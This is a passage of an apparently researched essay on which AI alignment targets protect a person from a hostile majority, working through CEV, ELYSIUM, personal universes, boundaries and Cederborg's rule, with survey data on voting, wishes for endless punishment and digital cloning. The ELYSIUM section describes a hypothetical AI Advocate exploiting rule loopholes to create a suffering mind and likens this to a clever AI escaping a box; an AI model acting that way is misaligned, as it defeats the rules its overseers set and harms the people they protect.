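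P could benefit from the same flaw. If punishing her copy were one of n options and the only one she disliked, her gap would also be about √n, and she could outvote a crowd of ordinary spectators. But the organisers could list the punishment many times, varying only details such as the day or the colour of the room. Once half the options included the punishment, P's gap would be back down to 2.

Cederborg thinks all these methods fail because they give a person no meaningful influence over which wishes about her the AI adopts. He wants to give everyone that influence. A reader of his 2025 post doubted that the problem was urgent, because developers would rather build AI systems that follow the developers' instructions. Tomasik had similarly predicted that armies and companies would never choose CEV. Cederborg replied to the reader that an obedient AI could be a step towards one that acts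 for everybody. Arbital recommends starting with an AI that does limited tasks, and attempting CEV only later.

### Would wiser people still want it?

The calculations so far use the crowd's current wishes, but CEV would extrapolate them first. The total in the base case would become negative if more than 400,000 of the 600,000 enjoyers stopped enjoying the punishment. If the copy's suffering doesn't count, more than 590,000 would have to stop. Reflection could also change the 400,000 people who were indifferent. If each came to dislike the punishment by slightly more than 1 unit, the total would be negative even if no enjoyer changed.

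Tomasik hoped that some cruel wishes would disappear once people learned what they involved, but he expected others to remain, noting that people who have thought carefully about abortion still disagree. One reader replied that the wish to torture sinful children "goes away with a slight increase in intelligence and wisdom", and another asked how anyone could guarantee that. Abortion is a weak comparison because people on both sides usually want to protect someone. Their disagreement shows that reflection may not lead everyone to the same view, but not that cruel wishes would survive it.

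Habryka makes the most hopeful recent argument in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He thinks the vast majority of people, including most dictators, would want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings if they had everything they needed and plenty of time to think. Dictators would no longer have to do the many terrible things they do to stay in power.

Even if Habryka is right, P might still be tortured. Habryka grants that someone who really hates a man named Bob could keep Bob on Earth and torture him for eternity. He argues that this would be a small evil compared with all the good in the rest of the universe. That may be true, but P loses the same kind of comparison in the base case.

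Habryka also doubts that people who want someone to dominate would create minds that suffer. He compares them to meat producers, whose ideal cow would be a pile of fat and muscle with no awareness. His argument may hold for someone who would accept any defeated enemy, but the crowd wants P specifically. An accurate copy of her could presumably suffer because she can, and a less accurate one might disappoint them.

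Several readers thought Habryka was too optimistic. One worried about religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka answered that it would take unusual commitment to keep such beliefs while knowing everything there is to know. The reader replied that a zealot who lost his faith might still want sinners to burn, because he had come to think a just world includes their suffering. Another reader thought that sadists want the feeling of power rather than power itself, and would probably stop if hurting people began to feel awful. In that case, many of the 600,000 might be satisfied with a convincing puppet, but this reader was unwilling to risk the fate of the world on it.

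A reader of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 reply in this argument, guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure. In the base case, that would be about 10,000 people, whose enjoyment would be far too small to outweigh a loss of 200,000 units. In a world of eight billion, it would be 80 million people, whose enjoyment would outweigh the loss 400 times over. If the AI adds up small pleasures, P's copy could be punished even if reflection left only 1 person in 100 sadistic.

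Readers also disagreed about whether reflection always leads a person to the same preferences. One suggested that good and evil might be acquired tastes, like beer. People who keep drinking beer come to enjoy it and are glad they did, while those who never start don't miss it. If so, a person's final preferences depend on what happened to him along the way. Another reader argued that tastes rest on beliefs about the world. A man who enjoys feeling superior would stop enjoying it if he fully accepted that he wasn't superior, and if he never accepts this, nobody has really extrapolated his wishes. But this makes the claim that reflection leads to the same preferences true partly by definition, because anyone who is still cruel at the end counts as not having finished reflecting.

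If people's final wishes depend on how they reach them, the crowd's wish to see P's copy punished has a lot of what Yudkowsky called spread. He thought spread should weaken a demand for action much more than a warning against acting, which would favour P. But that was part of the rule he demoted two days later.

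## Giving each person a separate world or a say over wishes about her

An AI that acts on humanity's combined wishes has to make one choice for everybody, and P loses because the others outnumber her. One response is to stop combining wishes and give each person a world of her own, where an AI could follow her wishes and ignore everyone else's. This separates wishes by territory, whereas the filters on external preferences separate them by subject.

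Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, divides building an AI for all humanity into learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He suspects that the values can't be combined without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes skipping that step. Superintelligent AIs would instead run a simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to her extrapolated wishes. She could enter it as an uploaded mind or keep her body, which robots would look after. Inside, she could be a king, a slave or a villain. Two people could share a universe if they came to want the same things, as long as they had the option of a "divorce".

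The other inhabitants of each person's universe could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Then the 600,000 enjoyers could each punish a zombie P in their own universe, and only the real P would have a complaint. But she would be complaining about what happens in other people's universes, where her wishes have no weight.

Spectators who want a P that really suffers are harder to satisfy. In the base case, one copy entertains the whole crowd. If each enjoyer ran her own, the 600,000 copies would together lose 114 billion units to produce 600,000 units of enjoyment. Even a utilitarian would forbid that, but with separate universes nobody adds up the gains and losses. A utilitarian would permit punishing one shared copy only if at least 200,001 people enjoyed it, whereas someone who rules her own universe needs nobody's agreement.

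Yampolskiy does say that the AIs should not infringe the preferences of other sentient beings, which would protect a copy that can suffer. But this is an additional rule that doesn't follow from giving each person a separate universe. He also claims that his approach is strictly better for everyone except people who want others to do worse, and he admits that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes. Someone who wants to torment P's copy could do so in their own universe, without sabotaging anyone else's.

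### ELYSIUM and OldSteve

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) adds rules about what people may do in their own worlds. It would give each person a personal utopia and an Advocate, an AI that represents her extrapolated wishes. The rules include "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using one's utopia as a weapon. An Advocate may create a mind only if that mind would enthusiastically agree to exist.

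These rules block the punishment in the base case. The copy does not want to suffer and, because it has P's mind, would presumably refuse to exist on those terms. This holds whether one person or eight billion would enjoy watching, so ELYSIUM in effect imposes a side constraint in every territory.

Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the parliament of delegates, replied that an Advocate could obey all these rules and still hurt someone. In his example, Bob doesn't want anyone to suffer. But he cares that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate looks for a way to punish him.

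The Advocate creates OldSteve, the man Steve would have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he had a duty to come into existence, so he agrees enthusiastically. He also suffers horribly, but only because of how his mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and doesn't believe in the duty, so he would find this horrifying. The Advocate can then make many slightly different OldSteves and keep them alive for a very long time.

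The Advocate creates OldSteve in order to hurt Steve, so the ban on weapons would cover this if it applies to purposes and not only to methods. Roko does not specify whether it does. It would be simpler to forbid creating any mind whose life is mostly misery, whatever it has agreed to. Roko suggests a similar test, based on how much of a created mind's existence is miserable, to back up informed consent.

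Cederborg accepts that people could close this particular loophole, but he worries that the Advocate is cleverer than the people who wrote the rules, so it will find loopholes that no human could. He compares this to keeping a clever AI in a box, where if it matters that the AI stays inside, nobody should build one that wants to get out.

That is a reason to distrust complicated rules, though it may be a weaker objection to very simple ones. A rule that Advocates could create no minds at all, for example, would prevent OldSteve from existing. But Roko points out that many people would want company, and would probably want to be at the top of their society. Someone might fill his utopia with companions who exist only to admire him. Banning such companions would prevent lives they would have enjoyed, even if better lives were possible for them.

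### Policing, hiding and paying

Roko first answered that the Advocates would be dangerous only if they were far more powerful than the AIs enforcing the rules. Separation should also leave the enforcers with less to do, because most crimes happen between people who are near each other, and hardly anyone pursues a vendetta across an ocean. Cederborg replied that his example already assumed perfect enforcement. OldSteve breaks none of the rules Cederborg had considered, so stronger enforcement would not stop him.

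Roko also said that AIs could help negotiate the rules at the start. But the negotiators would need a baseline that specifies what happens if they fail to agree. The random-dictator baseline seemed reasonable for years before anyone noticed how much it favoured people who want to hurt others.

Another suggestion was a "cosmic block" to hide people from one another. Bob's Advocate would not include Steve in its model of the world, so it could not have any wishes about him. Cederborg pointed out that Bob would still believe in punishing heretics, whether or not he could remember any. His Advocate would therefore look for them, and Steve would have left traces among his family and friends and at his workplaces.

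Hiding those traces would require wiping other people's memories of every conversation about Steve. Two friends who had once fallen out over him would no longer know why. An AI trying to work out what those friends would want if they were wiser would have less evidence to use. The block also hides Bob's world from Steve, so he never learns about OldSteve. This spares Steve the horror but doesn't help OldSteve.

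Roko granted that Bob might still create OldEve, a woman so similar to Steve that wanting to hurt people like her is really the same desire as wanting to hurt Steve. The remedy comes from Archipelago, an imaginary society described by the blogger Scott Alexander, where a central government teaches every child about the other communities and how to move to one. OldEve would get an honest account of her options and a chance to opt out. This would help a victim whom Bob's Advocate had kept ignorant, but it wouldn't help OldSteve, who isn't missing any information. Roko conceded that there is no sharp line between people who consent unwisely and people who are really willing.

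Roko also proposed that if one person spends resources on a computation, anyone else could prevent it by giving up the same amount. Both amounts would then be lost, so the two sides would have a reason to negotiate instead.

Suppose the 1,000,001 people have equal shares of the resources, and punishing a copy takes a thousandth of a share. By giving up everything she has, P could stop 1,000 of the enjoyers, and the other 599,000 would go ahead. The 400,000 indifferent people could stop the rest by giving up about 0.15 per cent of a share each, but they do not care enough. The 600,000 enjoyers could shut down P's own world by giving up a 600,000th of a share each.

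Cederborg makes a similar point about ten people who need very little and dislike nine others. The ten could give up nine of their ten shares to destroy everything the nine have, and live on the remaining share. In the same way, a majority of 55 per cent could ruin the other 45 per cent and keep a tenth of all the resources.

Roko answered that the system would have to forbid empty threats, and that a majority this hostile would have prevented ELYSIUM in the first place. Cederborg replied that the majority need not threaten anyone, because it can carry out its plan. He added that the majority might not have cared enough to risk blocking ELYSIUM, yet still be willing to hurt people once it could do so without giving up anything it wanted.

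### Boundaries around a person

A smaller territory might be easier to defend. Lakin, in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2023 defined boundaries as the "approximate causal separation of regions" in physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard and a digital firewall. *Agent membranes and formalizing “safety”* explores using such boundaries to define someone's safety. It adds the example of a person who protects her mind by filtering the information that goes in and out.

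*Agent membranes and causal distance* describes an agent's boundary mathematically as a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all effects between the agent and its surroundings pass. The more information gets in across the blanket, the more someone has pierced the agent's boundary.

The researcher known as Davidad used the idea in a plan for safe AI in December 2022. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he hypothesised that an AI could make an existential catastrophe unlikely by keeping certain features of possible futures near zero, and that these features are simple enough for people to understand. He was optimistic largely because researchers had made progress in formalising boundaries.

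P might welcome this approach because it treats boundaries as more basic than preferences, so no amount of enjoyment would entitle the crowd to cross one. But if the organisers worked only from what P had published, they could build and punish a copy without doing anything to her. They could even keep the copy secret from her. A boundary around P's body and mind gives her little protection against people who hurt someone she cares about elsewhere. Extending it to everything she cares about would make it overlap with other people's boundaries, since two sisters, for example, may both care what happens to their mother's house.

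The copy could have a boundary too. If it counts as an agent, organisers who cause it pain cross its boundary, so the rule might protect the copy even though it fails to protect P. But this requires someone to decide that a program can have a morally relevant boundary. Causal separation alone can't establish that, since a firewall also provides causal separation.

### A say over wishes about oneself

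Cederborg thinks it is better to stop a clever AI from wanting to hurt Steve than to try to protect him from it. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he proposes changing the parliament so that the AI takes a wish about Steve into account only if:

- the wish counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or
- Steve would approve of the AI's taking it into account.

The same rule applies to wishes about everyone else. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both conditions, so the heretics no longer face even an imaginary chance of the maximum punishment and have no reason to accept a lesser one.

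A later reviewer of the post suggested that the original flaw would be easier to see in a group of five people, one of them a sadist, with two goods, cake and spanking. Under the random-dictator baseline, the other four would each accept one spanking to avoid a one-in-five chance of ten spankings. Under Cederborg's rule, the sadist's wish has no weight, so the five only have to divide the cake.

The rule also blocks the punishment in the base case. The 600,000 wishes are about P, they show no concern for her, and she does not approve of them. Excluding them removes all the enjoyment and leaves a loss of 200,000 units, or 10,000 if the AI ignores the copy. The result would be the same with eight billion enjoyers. The rule also improves on the earlier filters by excluding an incidental sadist's wish, which Harsanyi's 1977 filter let through, and keeping the concern of P's friends, which Dworkin's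 filter left out.

Unlike Nozick's side constraint, Cederborg's rule removes only the crowd's wishes about P from the count and leaves the punishment as an option. Wishes that are not about P still count, so a firm's wish to profit from staging the punishment could outweigh P's loss if the profit were large enough. Cederborg thinks safety requires giving each person a say over wishes about her, but he doesn't claim that this is enough.

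One attraction of the rule is that it can give every person a say over which wishes about her the AI adopts without requiring the AI to bring about incompatible outcomes. If each person controlled every outcome she cared about, their demands would soon contradict each other. Having a say over these wishes doesn't guarantee that she will like the result, however. Roko objected that giving people influence over one AI's preferences would cause much more conflict than giving them separate places. It probably would, since people who share an AI still have to settle everything that is not about any one of them.

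The phrase "would approve" in the second condition could also be dangerous for P, because her delegate represents the person she would be after reflection. If the AI predicts that a wiser P would find the show funny, it might count the crowd's wishes even though she objects now. Requiring her approval both now and after reflection would be safer, because an objection at either point could block the wish.

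### Why Dave can crack his knuckles

Cederborg argued in 2025 that no AI that simply does what a group wants can give each person this influence. His example in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* is Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it. An AI could change him without side effects, and nobody would regard this as violating his rights.

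The group agrees about everything else, including how to share resources. All its members feel equally strongly about the knuckle cracking, and none has a further preference about individual autonomy or obeying the group. All of them, including Dave, agree that the group's will is to stop the knuckle cracking.

Cederborg concludes that no AI can both do what this group wants and give Dave meaningful influence over wishes about him, because the first means changing Dave and the second means leaving him alone.

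A group that adopts a bill of rights still gets what it wants when one of those rights blocks a majority, but nobody in this group wants a bill of rights. In a real population, many people care about autonomy, so an AI that followed their wishes might well leave Dave alone, but he would be safe only as long as enough of them kept caring about it.

The argument also relies on "meaningful influence" being strong enough to stop everyone else. If Dave's vote on his own knuckles counted a thousand times, he would have some influence, but eight billion people could still outvote him. They could also outvote P if she had any extra weight short of a veto, so Cederborg seems right to ask for more than that.

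He compares groups and their members to people and their cells. Gregg might want to upload his mind and have his old cells destroyed. An AI that did this would be serving Gregg but, unsurprisingly, would be bad for his cells. Similarly, an AI can serve a group while being very bad for one of its members. The comparison is imperfect because cells don't want anything, while a group's wishes are supposed to come from the people in it. But in the base case, too, 600,000 people's wishes produce a result that is terrible for the copy and bad for P.

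One reader of the 2025 post extended Baum's point about designers' choices, arguing that designers settle other people's disagreements using their own values and so in effect align the AI with what they themselves think is good. This applies equally to the rule that protects Steve. Cederborg answers that a group has no will of its own until someone chooses a way to settle disagreements, so a designer who gives individuals this protection is not overriding an existing will of the group.

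### Deciding whom a wish is about

Cederborg's rule depends on knowing which wishes are about Steve. If a wish counts as being about him whenever fulfilling it would affect him, then nearly every wish counts. Someone who wanted the same job as Steve would need his approval, and so would a neighbour who wanted to plant a tree that would shade Steve's garden.

A better test is whether the person with the wish would be just as satisfied if nothing bad happened to Steve. The rival would not mind if Steve found a better job elsewhere, so his wish is only about the job. By this test, only the spectators who would feel cheated if an actor replaced P have a wish about her.

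The rule is harder to apply to a wish that names nobody. The enjoyers could ask the AI to punish a copy of anyone who has P's fingerprints, memories and address. If a wish is about only the people it names, the rule does not cover this request. A broader reading, on which a wish is about everybody who fits its description, would cover it. Cederborg needs the broader reading for his own example, because the fanatics want to punish heretics in general. The table shows the effect of each reading, assuming the people concerned do not approve.

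| Wish | Only named people have a say | Everyone who fits has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Punish a copy of P | Left out | Left out |
| Punish a copy of anyone with P's memories | Counted | Left out |
| Punish all heretics | Counted | Left out |
| Make bank robbers suffer because they deserve it | Counted | Left out |
| Keep one's own savings safe | Counted | Counted |

The broader reading can still allow imprisonment. Someone who wants her savings to be safe would be just as pleased if every robber found honest work, so her wish is not about robbers. An AI could therefore lock them up to protect her. But a retributivist's wish that robbers get what they deserve no longer counts, even if retributivism is true.

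Excluding only descriptions that people have tailored to fit one person could keep general laws, but it would bring back the problem Cederborg was trying to solve. The enjoyers' request would be excluded. If P moved house, they would presumably change the address in their request instead of asking the AI to punish the new tenant, which shows that they meant P all along. But the fanatics' request would be allowed, because they sincerely want to punish every heretic, whoever that turns out to be.

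A wish to create someone rather like P and make her suffer isn't about any existing person, as with OldEve, so nobody alive would have a say over it. The rule could give a say to any mind the AI would create, but the AI could design that mind to approve, as Bob's Advocate did with OldSteve. These minds need a protection that doesn't depend on their approval, such as the ban on creating miserable lives.

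The condition about well-being can fail to protect P even when everyone knows the wish is about her. Suppose the 600,000 sincerely believe that a week of agony would purify P's soul. If sincerity is enough, their wishes count as concern for her, and the AI may add them up even though she objects. Judging concern by P's own idea of what is good for her would exclude those wishes.

Dave has the same problem if everyone else wants to change him because they think cracking his knuckles will ruin his joints. Their wish is a clear case of concern for his well-being, so it counts under the 2023 rule without his approval. But by the standard of the 2025 argument, an AI that changes him because of that wish has denied him meaningful influence. The rule would meet that standard better if it dropped the first condition and included only wishes that Dave approves of. However, the AI would then ignore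 friends who want to stop someone from drinking himself to death, unless he would approve of it listening to them.

The reader who proposed the cake example also doubted that a real superintelligence's goals would be nearly as clean and easy to analyse as these designs. If so, builders may struggle to identify which of an AI's goals concern P, even if they settle what "about" means.

### Allowing only Pareto improvements

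A different fix keeps the parliament and its imaginary lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. The fanatics could not vote to torture the heretics, because torture would make the heretics worse off. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg objects that with billions of people, anything a powerful AI did would make things worse for someone, and so would doing nothing. The delegates would therefore have no options to vote on.

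Two zealots are enough to prevent any AI from being a Pareto improvement over a world without AI, however much good it would do for everyone else. Suppose each regards the other as a heretic and thinks a powerful AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI. An AI that spares either of them then makes things worse by the other's standards, and one that punishes both makes things worse for both.

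This works only if no benefit could outweigh the zealots' objection. Suppose an AI could give everyone medicine worth 5 units, and each enjoyer would lose 1 unit from resenting that P got some too. Each enjoyer would still gain 4 units and P would gain 5, so giving everyone the medicine would be a Pareto improvement. Most grudges are probably like this. But two people in eight billion with grudges that no benefit could outweigh would be enough, and it is easy to believe that they exist.

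The answer changes if designers compare each option with the same AI standing idle. Idling then makes nobody worse off, so a rule that only forbids making anyone worse off would always permit it, even though it would benefit nobody.

Comparing each option with the parliament's imaginary lottery would permit far too much. In Cederborg's example, the heretics and the fanatics both prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery, so that punishment would count as a Pareto improvement. The repair would therefore allow the outcome it was meant to prevent.

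Designers could combine the two repairs by applying Cederborg's rule when they decide who is worse off. The zealots' anger about unpunished heretics would then not count as a loss, so it could no longer block every option. The combined rule would still forbid the punishment in the base case, because P's loss would count. But anyone with an ordinary interest at stake would keep a veto. For example, a shopkeeper could stop the AI from opening a better shop next door because the shopkeeper would lose customers.

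## What people say about majority rule and punishment

The fanatics, the zealots and the 600,000 people who would enjoy watching P's copy suffer are imaginary, but researchers have asked real people when a vote is a fair way to settle a disagreement and how many wrongdoers deserve endless pain. The answers give some idea of how far-fetched the base case is and of whether other people share P's objection to being outvoted.

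### Voting when a minority has more at stake

In *Intuitive Political Theory*, DeScioli and Bokemper (2019) asked participants in three US experiments how an imaginary group should make decisions. When its members had conflicting information or interests, participants generally preferred majority voting to consensus, leadership or chance. Support for voting fell considerably when a minority had more at stake than the majority.

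Bor, Mazepus and colleagues repeated this last experiment in five countries (*When Should the Majority Rule?*, 2021). They recruited people through universities in Denmark, Hungary and Russia, and through a website for small paid tasks in India and the United States. After excluding 121 people who failed a simple comprehension question, they had 690 participants.

Participants read three stories (Danish participants read only two), each about ten people who have talked for a while without agreeing. In the first, seven want to have dinner at a sushi restaurant, while three are allergic to fish and want Italian food. In the second, the ten have rented a boat. Seven want to go downriver to a beach, and three, who sunburn very easily, want to go upriver to a waterfall. In the third, the ten are selling a software company in which they all invested equally. Three did all the work and want a larger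 share of the profits, but the other seven want equal shares.

A control group read the same stories without the special stakes or the numbers, learning only that "some" people preferred each option. All participants then chose how the group in the story should decide.

| Country | Chose voting in the control group | Change in voting with a vulnerable minority | Change in consensus with a vulnerable minority |
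|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 65% | −38 points | +33 points |
| Hungary | 58% | −32 points | +27 points |
| United States | 57% | −31 points | +18 points |
| India | 49% | −26 points | +22 points |
| Russia | 44% | −26 points | +27 points |

Across all five countries, support for voting fell from 54 to 23 per cent, and support for consensus rose from 25 to 51 per cent. The control group's support for voting varied by country, but the drop was about the same size everywhere. In the story about the company, even the control group preferred consensus to voting, so people did not think voting suited every decision even when there was no vulnerable minority.

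P would welcome these results because requiring consensus gives her a veto. But it gives everyone else one too, as the Pareto rule does, so in the restaurant story one person who insisted on sushi could keep the whole group from eating. Participants who chose consensus may have expected seven reasonable people to give way once they heard about the allergies, without thinking that the other three had a right to block the majority.

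The results also fit utilitarianism, which would let the crowd punish P's copy. Suppose that each sushi lover would gain 1 unit from getting their choice and each allergic person would lose 5. Sushi then produces 7 units of benefit and 15 of loss, so a utilitarian would also oppose deciding by vote. With 70 sushi lovers and the same three allergic people, the utilitarian would choose sushi. Bor and colleagues did not vary the size of the majority, so their experiment can't show whether participants were protecting the three people however large the majority or only noticing that they had more to lose. P needs the first kind of protection, because even a vote weighted by stakes goes against her.

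Another difficulty is that the control group knew neither that one side was smaller nor that it had more at stake, so the drop in support could come from either fact or from both together. The minority in the study was also three people out of ten. If it were one in a million, participants might be more protective of someone completely alone, or they might think it unreasonable for one person to hold up everybody else.

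Bor and colleagues warn that their participants had nothing to gain from the decisions. People in a majority may like voting better when they expect to win, and the 600,000 would be judging a vote that gives them a show. The samples were also younger, richer and more liberal than their countries' populations. This weakens claims about what Danes or Russians in general believe more than it weakens the comparison between the two groups.

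Who gets to vote also seems to matter. Bor and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayes and Hibbing (2017) in which both black and white participants thought a vote favouring white citizens was less legitimate when fewer of the voters were black. In the base case, the copy has the most to lose but no vote. People who noticed this might object to the procedure even if they didn't object to majorities deciding such things.

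### How many people want endless punishment?

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues describe people who combine complete certainty, hatred of an enemy they see as evil, and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They worried that such people might one day use advanced AI to punish their enemies forever. The idea seemed extremely far-fetched to them until they surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries, looking for people who want others to suffer without end. They analysed the answers of 1,084, leaving out those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or badly contradicted themselves.

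Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that if hell did not exist, we should create it "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever"; that they would create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever" if they could; and that the world should have such a system. They also said how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, from "Not at all" to "Forever", and what proportion of humanity deserves to suffer it forever.

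Many people agreed with one of the statements but gave answers elsewhere that didn't fit with that. The main results therefore include only those who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it.

| Statement | United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
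| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

The additional questions made a large difference. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that people should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. The first figure alone would make the desire for endless punishment look almost five times as common as the last figure does.

Some participants may have answered carelessly, especially the Pakistani participants, only 13 per cent of whom passed the checks. But someone clicking at random would meet all three conditions only about 4 per cent of the time, because the question about duration had eleven possible answers. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar, though somewhat less harsh, answers.

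People who paid attention but did not take the questions literally are harder to rule out. Althaus and colleagues suspect that many respondents in a hurry use such a question to condemn evil people as strongly as the scale allows. A person who does this consistently would pass every check. The samples also came from online panels, which may not represent their countries. In one American panel, 39 per cent of participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent in another.

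If everyone who met the three conditions for the statement about hell also got one unit of enjoyment from punishing P's copy, the highest figure in the first column would mean that about 140,000 of 1,000,001 people enjoyed it, too few to outweigh the loss of 200,000 units. The highest figure in the second column, a quarter of the population, would be enough. So the base case needs a larger hostile crowd than these surveys found, but a utilitarian calculation could approve the punishment with a crowd about the size found in some countries.

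This comparison is generous to the organisers, because the respondents wanted evil people to suffer and P is innocent. It would be odd to count the respondents as supporters of punishing someone who had done nothing just because they might want P punished if they mistakenly thought she was a murderer.

If the copy suffers at the same rate forever, its loss grows without limit, unlike in the base case. That loss will eventually exceed the total enjoyment of any finite number of spectators who each gain one unit. A planner who adds utilities would have to refuse the punishment these respondents asked for, unless the spectators also kept enjoying it forever.

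### Believing in hell, wanting it and enjoying it

Surveys about religion do not show wider support for punishment, even though most Americans in them say they believe in hell, because someone can believe in hell and hope that it is empty. According to ChurchLeaders' *Lifeway Research*, 59 per cent of Americans said in one survey that hell is a real place of endless punishment for certain people. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* reports a figure of nearly 57 per cent from a later round with more than 3,000 adults.

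A belief about what people deserve is closer to a wish. A quarter of Americans in the earlier survey said that even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation, up from 18 per cent in 2014. Earls (2021) reports that this belief was more common among people aged 35 to 49 (32 per cent) than among those aged 65 and older (18 per cent), so it doesn't seem to be confined to an older generation. Anyone who holds this belief and has ever committed a small sin must think that they deserve damnation too, whereas P's crowd would not be subject to the punishment it favours.

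One American poll did ask about a named person, Osama bin Laden. Baptist News Global reports that about two thirds of Catholics, white mainline Protestants and minority Christians agreed that he was in hell, compared with fewer than half of people with no religion. Stephen Prothero, a professor of religion, thought the numbers were low and suggested that the word "eternally" in the question had made some people hesitate. Respondents were more divided about whether the raucous celebrations of bin Laden's death were consistent with Christian values. Some people evidently believe he is suffering a punishment he deserves but are still uneasy about celebrating his death.

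Others have thought cheering is appropriate. Thomas Aquinas, quoted by Althaus and colleagues, wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". A spectator might rejoice because she thinks justice has been done or because she likes to see people in pain. Harsanyi's filter depends on distinguishing these motives. The three statements in the survey don't distinguish them, because none mentions watching the punishment or taking pleasure in it.

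Althaus and colleagues measured sadism separately, using a questionnaire they chose because it contains nothing about people deserving to suffer. Its correlation with wanting to create hell was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that differences in sadism account for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's rankings on the question about hell. Careless answers could make the relationship look weaker than it is. Even so, most of the variation must come from something else, such as religious belief, anger at injustice or not thinking much about the question.

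Wanting to make everyone live by one's own principles correlated more strongly, at 0.37. Excluding only sadistic pleasure might therefore not be enough to protect P, because a person who wants her to suffer for the sake of a principle may get no pleasure from her suffering. Such a person may also be harder to satisfy with an actor or a puppet.

People can also have vivid wishes that they would not act on. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky begins his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, which ends with Hitler in unending agony. According to Althaus and colleagues, Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on it. An AI that counted this fantasy as his preference would be mistaken. It might make the same mistake about many of the people who said in a questionnaire that they would create hell. Whether reflection would change their minds is a separate question.

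People also answer more freely when their answers have no consequences for them. Agreeing that evil people should suffer forever takes a second, whereas running a prison takes staff, money and a willingness to hear the prisoners. This would normally be a good reason to discount the answers, but Althaus and colleagues point out that it may become weaker, because a sufficiently powerful AI could make getting what one wants as quick and abstract as filling in a survey.

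### Copying someone who said no

P's first complaint is that she refused to let anyone copy her. Iwasaki (2024), in *Digital Cloning of the Dead*, tested how much people care about such a refusal. American adults read about a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident and whose friends consider using a company's service to recreate her digitally. Participants first rated how socially acceptable this was without knowing her wishes. Iwasaki then told some that the woman had agreed to it while alive and the rest that she had refused, and asked them to rate it again.

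When she had agreed to the recreation, 58 per cent thought it was acceptable, compared with 3 per cent when she had refused. When nobody knew what she wanted, about 11 per cent thought it was acceptable, rising to 27 per cent if her parents agreed.

The friends in this story are grieving and mean the woman no harm, and the service does not hurt the digital version of her. So participants seem to have objected to copying a person against her will, whatever the purpose and whether or not the copy could feel anything. This supports treating the decision to simulate P as P's own. Presumably even fewer people would approve of recreating the woman to torment her, but their sympathy might depend on her being young and innocent, and Iwasaki did not ask about a hated criminal.

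Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* also describes a survey about living people. Only 3 per cent of the Americans surveyed strongly disagreed that individuals should be protected by the law or others from unauthorised AI replicas of their voice and appearance. A replica of P's voice contains much less of her than a model of her mind does, so someone who wants to protect her voice has at least as much reason to protect her mind.

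P could cite these surveys to show that her objection is not unusual. But she would be unwise to rest her case on them, because a poll, like a vote, measures majority opinion, and a later poll could go against her.

The answers are more useful for choosing a rule about people who have left no instructions. In Iwasaki's study, 59 per cent of participants opposed being digitally recreated themselves, and 28 per cent said they would agree to it if they were the woman in the story. Iwasaki tentatively favours banning recreation unless the person has agreed to it. The minority who want to be recreated can then sign a form, and everyone else is protected without having to know that such services exist. If recreation were instead allowed unless the person had objected, P would still be protected because she objected, but a neighbour who had never heard of simulation would not be.
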